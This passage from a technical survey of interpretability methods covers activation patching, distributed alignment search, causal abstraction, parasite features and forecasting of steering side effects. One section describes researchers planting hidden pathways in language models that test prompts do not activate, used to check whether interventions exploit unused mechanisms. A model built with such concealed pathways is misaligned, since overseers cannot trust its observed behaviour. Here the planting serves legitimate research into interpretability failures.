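| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of it that later computation uses | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |

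In the residual stream, the result hardly depends on the part of the direction that has no effect on the name movers. In the MLP, most of the effect vanishes when the researchers remove the part that the layer's output weights map to zero, even though that part does nothing by itself. The layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space have no effect on the output. This leaves many ways to combine a part that has no effect with one that does. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues still found a direction with an even stronger effect.

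Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. Their counterexample is a toy network from the original paper with the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and the output $2h_2 + h_3$. Patching $h_3$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of the $h_3$ direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along it gives an output of only 1.8. By that calculation, the test would classify $h_3$ as an illusion, even though everyone agrees that it carries the signal.

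The calculation uses the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, but swapping projections requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt 5$, and patching along this direction changes the output to 5, so $h_3$ passes the test after all. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it removes the objection.

The toy network doesn't support the test either. Its output depends on a single direction in the hidden space, so the direction built to be an illusion has the same rescaled part as $h_3$ and also passes. The test can separate good directions from bad ones only when the output depends on many directions, as in GPT-2.

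Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction had an IIA of only 4.2%, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a circuit can spread a signal over several components, so a component that removes almost half of the preference still matters. That seems fair, but anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected this direction. In a second experiment, on factual recall, the swaps did change the model's answers, but Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues are right that such a direction could simply mean "give this answer".

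Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because these directions reveal real facts about the network's geometry. Whether the word fits depends on the claim being made. The prediction that patching this direction will change the answer is correct, but the patch doesn't establish that the network uses the direction to represent name position.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models, tuned so that none of the test prompts would activate them. The models behaved as before, and the researchers could tell which interventions relied on a pathway by switching it off. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When DAS was trained on models with the more easily detectable kinds of pathway, 81%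 to 100% of its successes on this task got most of their effect from the planted pathways. So an optimiser will often find an unused pathway if there is a convenient one.

Liu and Chen developed a test that works on unmodified models, without a planted pathway. They rerun the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on unusual activity. For every model and task, at most 0.8% of standard interventions' successes failed this test. The main exceptions were versions of DAS that weren't allowed to use the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of these versions' successes at choosing between "is" and "are" depended on unusual activity.

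This is only partly reassuring about standard interventions. The test detected 80% to 94% of the false successes on planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

### Locating a fact and editing it

The same distinction helps to explain a puzzle about where models store facts. Causal tracing is a denoising experiment in which researchers add noise to the subject's name in a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", restore one internal activation at a time, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the results don't predict which layer is best to edit, even though the layer where restoration works best seems the natural choice. They point out that many researchers had validated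 a location by editing it successfully, without checking whether editing would have worked as well elsewhere.

For example, suppose a network's output is $A + D$, where $A$ carries the fact and $D$ is always 0. Tracing finds an effect at $A$ and none at $D$. But if $A$ is 1 on this prompt, changing the weights so that $D$ becomes −1 makes the output 0, just as editing $A$ can.

Makelov and colleagues argue that real edits can work much as the diagonal patch did. ROME, a common editing method, adds a simple matrix to an MLP's output weights, $W' = W + ab^\top$. For hidden activations $x$, this adds $(b^\top x)\,a$ to the layer's output. Removing the projection onto a direction $v$ from the hidden activations adds $-(v^\top x)\,Wv$. Both changes are a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input, and the researchers could often find a $v$ that closely imitates the edit. Part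 of that $v$ can lie in dimensions that the output weights ignore, where it adds nothing to $Wv$ and only helps $v^\top x$ distinguish the subject from others. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact.

Causal tracing can still correctly predict what happens when someone restores an activation. Changing the weights is a different intervention, so its effects need to be tested separately.

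### Controls

Using several types of ablation is the easiest check. If zero, mean and resampled ablations give similar results, the choice of replacement probably isn't responsible for them. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation factor fixed, which removes one known source of distortion. Running both noising and denoising takes little extra work and would have revealed the name mover that lost most of its apparent effect.

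Removing random features shows how much damage to expect from any removal, provided that they match the chosen features in how often and how strongly they are active. Removing a latent that is nearly always zero would usually change nothing, so it would be too weak a control. A random direction is also too weak a control for a direction found by optimisation. A fairer comparison is to run the same optimisation in a setting where it should fail, as Makelov and colleagues did with random weights.

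Joint interventions help with both kinds of error. Removing a feature together with its likely backups can reveal redundancy, and removing it while freezing later components separates its direct effect from how those components respond. Patching the whole activation as well as the chosen part can expose the subspace illusion, in which patching the part has the expected effect but patching the whole does not. Patching the whole could also fail for other reasons, such as the activation carrying other information that cancels the effect, so this result is a reason to investigate the explanation further rather than reject it immediately.

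A fixed side-effect budget, like Sadeghi and Becker's, makes comparisons between features or directions fairer, but neither the budget nor staying close to natural activations at the point of the change ensures that an intervention works through the normal mechanism. On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen found that successes through planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did, so rejecting the most distant cases would have removed more of the genuine successes. Penalising unusual activity in later layers worked better. In GPT-2, it cut the share of DAS successes that relied on the easily detectable pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the researchers barred DAS from the directions the model normally uses, at least 92% of the remaining successes went through the planted pathways, even with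 the penalty.

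## Testing a hypothesis about a whole computation

A claim such as "this network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third" describes several parts and how they fit together. It implies a result for every possible change to the intermediate sum, so ablating one feature can't test it. Researchers instead write the claim as an algorithm, make the same change in the algorithm and in the network, and compare their outputs.

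### An algorithm, a network and an alignment

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that a network's weights already give a complete causal account of it, but one too detailed to understand. They ask when a simpler algorithm is a faithful account of the network. They compare the algorithm with the network by treating both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others.

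A hypothesis consists of an algorithm and an alignment. The alignment maps each intermediate variable $X$ of the algorithm to its own part $\Pi_X$ of the network and translates that part's activations into values of $X$. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if setting a variable in the algorithm always leads to the same output as setting its counterpart in the network.

Nobody knows in advance which activations stand for a sum of 9, for instance. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying the activations from a run in which the sum is 9. For a set $D$ of pairs of base input $b$ and source input $s$, the score of an alignment is

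$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\tau\big(N_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(s)}(b)\big) = A_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the network and $A$ is the algorithm. Each is run on the base input, with one part set to the value it has on the source input. The function $\tau$ turns the network's output into an answer, usually by taking the most probable token. The bracket is 1 if this answer matches the algorithm's and 0 otherwise.

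Suppose the algorithm adds $a$ and $b$ to get $S$, then adds $c$. On the base input (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the answer is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9. Running the algorithm on the base input with $S$ set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network implements this algorithm, it should also output 12 on the base input when the activations corresponding to $S$ are replaced with those from the source input.

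The table shows three networks, each with two hidden units, $u$ and $v$, and the output $u + v$. All three add correctly on unaltered runs. The algorithm predicts 12 for both sources.

| Hidden units | Part aligned with $S$ | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = a + b$, $v = c$ | $u$ | 12 | 12 |
| $u = a$, $v = b + c$ | $u$ | 9 | 9 |
| $u = a$, $v = b + c$ | $v$ | 12 | 16 |
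| $u = a + b + c$, $v = 0$ | $u$ | 15 | 19 |

The alignment in the third row passes on the first source by coincidence. That source exceeds the base by 3 in every position, so replacing any two of the numbers gives 12. Over all pairs of inputs with numbers from 1 to 10, its IIA is only 0.067, because the answers agree only if $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount from base to source.

### Causal scrubbing

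Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with others that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get their activations from random inputs.

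If $u$ carries only $a + b$, replacing its value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (2, 1, 8) should not change the answer, since $a + b$ is 3 for both inputs. The answer stays at 6 in the first network but changes to 7 in the second, where $u = a$.

Hypotheses that claim little pass causal scrubbing easily. If someone claims only that $u$ depends on $a$ and $b$, the replacement has to come from an input with the same $a$ and $b$, which changes nothing in either network. Any description of an unused part also passes, such as unit B in the two-unit network, because replacing its value never affects the output. Geiger and colleagues fit causal scrubbing into the same framework as activation patching, circuit analysis and steering, so like those methods, it requires researchers to state what each part is supposed to represent.

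### Searching for directions that carry the variables

A network can follow an algorithm and still fail if the researcher swaps the wrong units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

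$$H_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $H_1 + H_2$ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. But if $H_1$ carries $x_1$, copying $H_1$ from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should make the answer "true". The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$, and swapping these coordinates always gives the right result.

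Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used to find single directions, can also find such a rotation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a matrix $R$, whose $k$ rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, to match the algorithm's answers. The intervention swaps only the part of the activation that lies along those directions:

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + R^\top (R h_s - R h_b)$$

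Geiger and colleagues applied this method to a small network that judges whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$. Their hypothesized algorithm, which first works out the two inner equalities, reached an IIA of 100%.

A hypothesis can get a perfect score even if the part of the network being tested hasn't computed the hypothesized variable. In one experiment, a language model had to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that scored perfectly for the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". On closer inspection, the subspace contained separate representations of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the intervention had the predicted effect.

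Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to use for each variable. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to say "yes" only if a price lay between two given amounts, and it got about 85% of cases right. The researchers tested four algorithms that would solve the task. The two that compare the price with one or both bounds reached an IIA of at least 0.85. The other two, which use the midpoint of the bounds or store the interval as one item, peaked at around 0.72.

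The difference is larger relative to the baseline of random rotations, which scored about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the others. Learning the rotation added about 35 points for the first two and 12 for the others. This was good evidence for choosing among the four, although Alpaca could be using a fifth algorithm that nobody tested.

### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

Most scores fall between success and failure. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, each from 1 to 10, with perfect accuracy, and used DAS to test several algorithms at each layer. They could locate the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. Between those layers, algorithms that first add two of the numbers fit partially, and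 the one that starts with $a + b$ fit best. This is probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, so it has no access to $c$ when it processes $b$.

An IIA of 0.7 could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong on every input, or exactly right on some inputs and useless on the rest. If the algorithm holds for a share $q$ of inputs, and a swap works only when both base and source are among those inputs, the IIA is $q^2$. An IIA of 0.7 would then mean that the algorithm holds for about 84% of inputs.

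Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different algorithms to different inputs. Inputs that fit none of the candidates go to a trivial algorithm, which produces the answer without intermediate steps and so can't be wrong about those inputs. The share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms measures how strong the combined hypothesis is. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs with an IIA of 1. Two combinations covered 75% and 88%.

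The method measures which swaps succeed, then lists the inputs for each algorithm. This describes the network more accurately, but predicting the result of a swap on an unlisted input would require a rule for which algorithm applies, such as "the network adds $a$ and $b$ first when $a$ is small".

### RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The IIA for one variable can be high even if the swap also changes things it should leave alone. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Jing Huang and colleagues, tests whether an intervention changes the target attribute and preserves the others. Suppose a method identifies a part of an activation as storing a city's country. Copying that part from Tokyo's activation to Paris's should make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. One score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, a second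 measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the benchmark averages the two. A method that replaces the whole activation would score about 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while one that changes nothing would get the reverse, so each would average about 50%.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a network represents the variables of a given algorithm. In the original results for the second track, distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than neurons.

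DAS did not find every variable. One hypothesis in the benchmark is that a model adding two-digit numbers uses a separate variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that rotations can't align the model with the carry variable. The model might add in some other way, or a rotation might be too limited a map to find the variable.

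### The flexibility objection

Causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. In principle, a researcher could use any reversible map $\phi$ to transform the activation, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

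- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The sum example shows why such a map exists. Since every input has its own activation, $\phi$ can work like a lookup table. It can send the activation for (1, 2, 3) to coordinates that record $S = 3$ along with the rest of the input. Changing $S$ to 9 creates a combination of coordinates that needn't belong to any real input, so $\phi$ can map it back to any activation from which the network outputs 12. The third assumption ensures that such an activation exists. The addition is then done by the map, so the perfect score isn't evidence of how the network adds.

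These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, if their arithmetic is exact, transformers almost surely meet the second before training. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

Sutter and colleagues also trained reversible neural networks to act as $\phi$. They used sentences like the ones about John and Mary, and an algorithm with a single variable for the order of the names. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The maps also aligned the algorithm well with trained models too small to learn the task, so the fifth assumption isn't necessary in practice. But for one algorithm for the equality task, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map, which the researchers attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

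One reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, and a lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. The IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. But the maps did work on new test data in the other experiments, so splitting one dataset at random is too weak a check. A stricter test would use new kinds of input and new kinds of intervention, such as removing the part that the map identifies.

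Another reply is to allow only rotations. As Pythia-410M learned the task, the IIA of a linear map roughly followed the model's accuracy, while the IIA of an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that there was no known example of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences provide clear examples. But researchers who look only for linear variables are unlikely to find non-linear ones, so the lack of examples isn't strong evidence that none exist.

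A compromise is to allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. Simpler maps became sufficient as Pythia-410M trained, which suggests that a map's complexity is informative. But it is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and researchers never settled the same debate about probes. Running the search on a network with random weights at least gives a baseline. If the search also finds a map with 100% accuracy there, the same score on the trained network is very little evidence for the hypothesis.

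### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

The newer work by Sutter and colleagues shows that limiting the map to linear functions isn't enough either. If $\phi$ multiplies the activation by an invertible matrix, swapping the first new coordinate has the effect

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + w\, r^\top (h_s - h_b), \qquad r^\top w = 1$$

where $r$ is the first row of the matrix and $w$ is the first column of its inverse. With a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same vector. With a general linear map they can differ, so the intervention can read one concept and write another.

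Suppose $h_1$ is 1 for sentences with a feminine subject and −1 for sentences with a masculine one, and the model writes a plural verb if $h_2$ is above 3. On all the test sentences, $h_2$ is 0. With $r = (1, 0.5)$ and $w = (0, 2)$, a swap from a feminine sentence into a masculine one adds 4 to $h_2$, and the verb becomes plural. A rotation can add at most 1, so the verb stays singular. The linear map makes it look as though the model uses gender to decide whether a verb is plural.

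Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found this example in Pythia-1b using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. A parasite feature resembles the subspace illusion, but the direction that affects the output can be one the model uses on ordinary text. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

Their map also aligned Llama-3.1 8B with the carry. To check the result, they moved activations to different points in the two-dimensional plane the map found. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but moving along the other changed the answer by 10. Removing the plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so the small drop doesn't prove the model never uses the plane. But the same method could also make the carry add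 or subtract numbers other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

By contrast, for a genuine variable such as subject-verb number agreement, the singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions of the plane where an intervention produces singular and plural verbs. Mapping the plane like this tests many interventions that the training never used, so it is a better check than a high IIA on more swaps of the same kind.

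### Several explanations with perfect scores

Even without a flexible map, different algorithms can all pass the test. For example, a network could have separate units for $a$, $b$ and $c$ and add all three at once. An algorithm that adds $a$ and $b$ first has an IIA of 1 if $S$ corresponds to the units for $a$ and $b$ together, and so does one that adds $b$ and $c$ first if $S$ corresponds to the units for $b$ and $c$.

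In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tried only two algorithms built from simpler logic gates and found 159 alignments with the network that gave a perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

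They also searched in the opposite order, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves and then interpreting the neurons. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, which had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

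Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves several candidates, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Larger models might have fewer alternatives relative to their size, but nobody has shown this. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the network with separate units, both algorithms correctly predict the effects of swapping the units aligned with their variables, so a researcher who wants only those predictions can use either. The predictions don't support the claim that the network adds $a$ and $b$ first, which would matter to someone who planned to retrain the network or find the step where errors arise. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related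 theoretical point that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable. That information has to come from the alignment.

### Statistical guarantees

Even for a fixed alignment, an IIA is usually an estimate from a sample of swaps. Researchers may also watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which biases the result. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a stated distribution of interventions $\Pi$:

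$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,i) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}[Z]$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the network and the explanation disagree and 0 if they agree. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, a standard bound puts the estimate within $\varepsilon$ of $F$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent tests. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 tests. Asiaee's method uses wider intervals that hold for every sample size at once, so a researcher can check the score after each test and stop at any time. It can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if the calculation gives those results less weight to compensate.

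A version of the bound that accounts for the variance of the results needs far fewer tests. Asiaee shrank a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to the 256 with the most variable activations, and tested whether the smaller network matched the original when some of their units took values from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the estimated fidelity was 0.99, and 64 tests were enough to certify that it was at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 for the simpler bound. For the same network and explanation, a 50% chance of a swap lowered the estimate to 0.69, so no such certificate was possible.

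The method also works for circuits. In the case of GPT-2 small's circuit for the John and Mary sentences, 102 tests certified that 13 heads recover at least 90% of the original behaviour on average. Asiaee limits the recovery on each prompt to between 0% and 100%, so recoveries above 100% on some prompts can't offset shortfalls on others.

The guarantee covers the average of the chosen score for the stated inputs and interventions. It doesn't establish that the score measures the right thing. A random network aligned through a flexible enough map could be certified as having a high IIA, and so could a parasite feature. The basic guarantee applies to a single alignment chosen in advance, so someone who tries many alignments and reports the best one has to correct for the number tried.

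### Networks trained to follow an algorithm

Instead of searching a finished network for an algorithm, researchers can train the network to follow one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call their method interchange intervention training. They choose the algorithm and the alignment first, then adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

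$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(A_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b),\; N^\theta_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(s)}(b)\Big)$$

DAS later used the same kind of loss to learn a map for a fixed network.

Their smallest example again decides whether two inputs are both 1. It starts with

$$H_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and answers "true" if $H_1 + H_2$ exceeds 1. All four answers are right. But if $H_1$ comes from a run on (1, 0) and $H_2$ from a run on (0, 1), the algorithm's answer is "true" and the network's sum is only 0.95. There are 16 pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, and 6 of the 32 interventions fail, for an IIA of 81.25%. A single training step raised the two large weights and lowered the threshold slightly, which brought the IIA to 100% without changing any of the ordinary answers.

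If the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the algorithm must be an abstraction of the network. On realistic tasks, researchers can train on only a sample of pairs and the loss rarely reaches zero, so they still have to measure the IIA. Geiger and colleagues tried the method on three larger tasks. In one, the network saw four handwritten digits, and the first digit determined which of the other three it should name. Interchange intervention training gave better generalisation and a higher IIA than training on extra tasks or extra data derived from the same algorithm. *CAuSE* (2025) uses this kind of training in a method that explains the decisions of classifiers with several types of input in ordinary language.

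The guarantee covers swaps between values that occur on real inputs, but not setting the aligned part to zero or amplifying it tenfold. The result also explains only the network with the new weights, so it can't show how an existing model solves the task.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues for building readable variables into the architecture. A customer-service system, for example, could calculate a refund as a number that people can check and change before the system acts. Yang offers no experiments and acknowledges that nobody has a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose language model. A built-in variable would remove the need to search for an alignment, but forecasts of what happens when it is changed could still be wrong if the network passes the same information forward by another route. Changing the refund from \$500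 to \$50 would have the intended effect only if every later step took the amount from that variable.

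## Forecasting an intervention before making it

The result of an intervention is easy to explain after seeing it. If ten vague explanations each had an independent 10% chance of fitting the result, at least one would fit about 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). In the strictest test, researchers therefore commit to a forecast first, then check it on interventions they did not use to form it.

A forecast that passes may still work only in limited cases, such as new inputs for features that someone has already steered, or new features when the intervention is small. The output score and the change in token confidence don't meet the strict standard, because both need a trial intervention on the feature in question. The classifier in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) has a similar limit because it needs internal states from a steered run. It uses them to predict, before the model finishes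 writing, whether the steering will succeed, be too weak or go too far. It identified at least 87% of the runs that went too far, but often confused successful steering with steering that was too weak.

Researchers can forecast an intervention's effects from statistics about the feature, from the network's gradients, or from the results of past interventions on other features.

### Side effects forecast from a latent's statistics

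In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan studied 300 latents from an existing SAE for each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B). For each latent, Duan added the decoder direction at strength 1 to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the latent strongly and others barely or not at all.

Duan wanted to forecast two properties of the result. The first is stability, or how consistently the latent changes the logits across contexts. With $\Delta\ell_i$ for the vector of logit changes in context $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ for the average over $n$ contexts,

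$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos\big(\Delta\ell_i,\; \overline{\Delta\ell}\big)$$

A second version takes the absolute value of each cosine, so it also gives a high score to a latent whose effects lie along one line but reverse direction between contexts. If a latent changes only one logit, raising it by 3 in 60% of contexts and lowering it by 2 in the rest, the first version gives 0.2 and the second gives 1.

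The second property is spread, the number of features in a later layer's SAE whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Some of the tests divide this count by the average size of the logit change, because a latent with hardly any effect would otherwise appear to have few side effects.

The predictors came from four families, all computed without steering:

- Decoder geometry includes the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and crowding, which is the average absolute cosine between the latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours.
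- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the latent is active.
- Co-activation statistics describe which other latents tend to be active at the same time.
- Direct logit effect is the decoder direction multiplied by the unembedding matrix, summarised by its size and by how much of it falls on a few tokens.

These forecasts plausibly work for small pushes, because the effect of a small push on a later feature depends mainly on how much the decoder direction overlaps with the direction that feature responds to. A decoder direction in a crowded part of the space probably overlaps with the directions that many later features respond to.

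Duan fitted a linear regression to four fifths of the latents, used it to forecast the rest, and repeated this until every latent had a forecast. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and measurement for three sets of predictors. In order, they are how often the latent is active, how strongly it is active, and all the predictors except activation strength.

| Setting | Stability | Spread |
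|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 / 0.25 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.30 / 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 / 0.29 / 0.59 | −0.05 / 0.02 / 0.61 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.09 / 0.12 / 0.40 | 0.14 / 0.29 / 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.02 / −0.02 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.25 / 0.63 |

The full set of predictors did best in every case. Some of its success on spread comes from forecasting how large the effect will be. In Llama, its correlation was 0.63 for spread but 0.47 for spread divided by the size of the logit change, which still beat the two baselines, at 0.16 and 0.23. In Gemma, no set of predictors could forecast the absolute version of stability (the full set's correlation was 0.03).

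### Choosing latents that nobody has steered

Duan then used the forecasts to choose which latents to steer with. Duan fitted a regression to some of the latents and used it to rank the others by how clean their effects should be, where "clean" means high stability and low spread. Duan took 25 to 32 latents from each end of the ranking, keeping the forecast effect sizes similar, and steered with them on new passages. The table compares the latents ranked cleanest with those ranked messiest, using the absolute version of stability.

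| Setting | Stability (cleanest / messiest) | Spread per unit of effect (cleanest / messiest) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its difference in spread isn't statistically significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. Pythia improved on stability, while Gemma and Llama improved on spread. The other differences could easily be due to chance.

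Comparing the two ends of a ranking also makes it look more useful than it is, because the practical alternative is to pick latents at random. In Gemma, randomly chosen latents had a spread of 0.434, almost the same as the 0.433 of those ranked cleanest. The ranking helped to avoid bad latents there but not to find good ones. In Llama, even the cleanest group had a stability of 0.22, so the logit change in a typical context had little in common with the average change. This fits the finding by Hoang and colleagues that few latents have one consistent effect.

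No single statistic worked in every setting. Crowding was the best predictor of spread in GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.47, while the size of the direct logit effect was best in Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46). For stability, the best predictor was crowding in Pythia, the length of the encoder vector in Gemma and the length of the decoder vector in Llama. The results differ partly because of how the SAEs were built. Decoder vectors all have the same length in the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma SAEs, so their length can't predict anything there, but it varies in Llama. The procedure transfers better than any one statistic because it fits new weights in each setting.

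Fitting those new weights requires steering results for some latents in the same model and SAE, so the effects of steering a given latent can be forecast before intervening on it, but only after intervening on others. Even replacing Llama's SAE with one four times as wide made the selection less reliable. The full set of predictors still forecast the measured properties well, but the latents it ranked cleanest were no longer significantly better on either measure than those it ranked messiest.

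The pushes were also tiny, changing the next-token predictions by an average KL divergence of at most 0.007 in the selection tests on GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. Duan repeated the GPT-2 test at half and double the strength. The advantage in stability held at both, but the advantage in spread disappeared at double strength. Changing what a model writes usually takes a much harder push, so the forecasts may not apply there.

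### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied ordinary steering vectors at strengths that visibly change the text. They built a mean-difference vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as concision and thoroughness, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers steered with those vectors, and another language model scored the resulting texts on all 67 behaviours.

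Between a third and a half of the possible side effects were statistically significant, and many were asymmetric. In Gemma-3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't forecast both effects correctly.

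Their own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. Let $v_i$ be the steering vector for behaviour $i$, and $r_j$ a linear probe that reads behaviour $j$ a few layers later. They fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts later activations from earlier ones on unsteered text, and forecast the side effect as

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i$$

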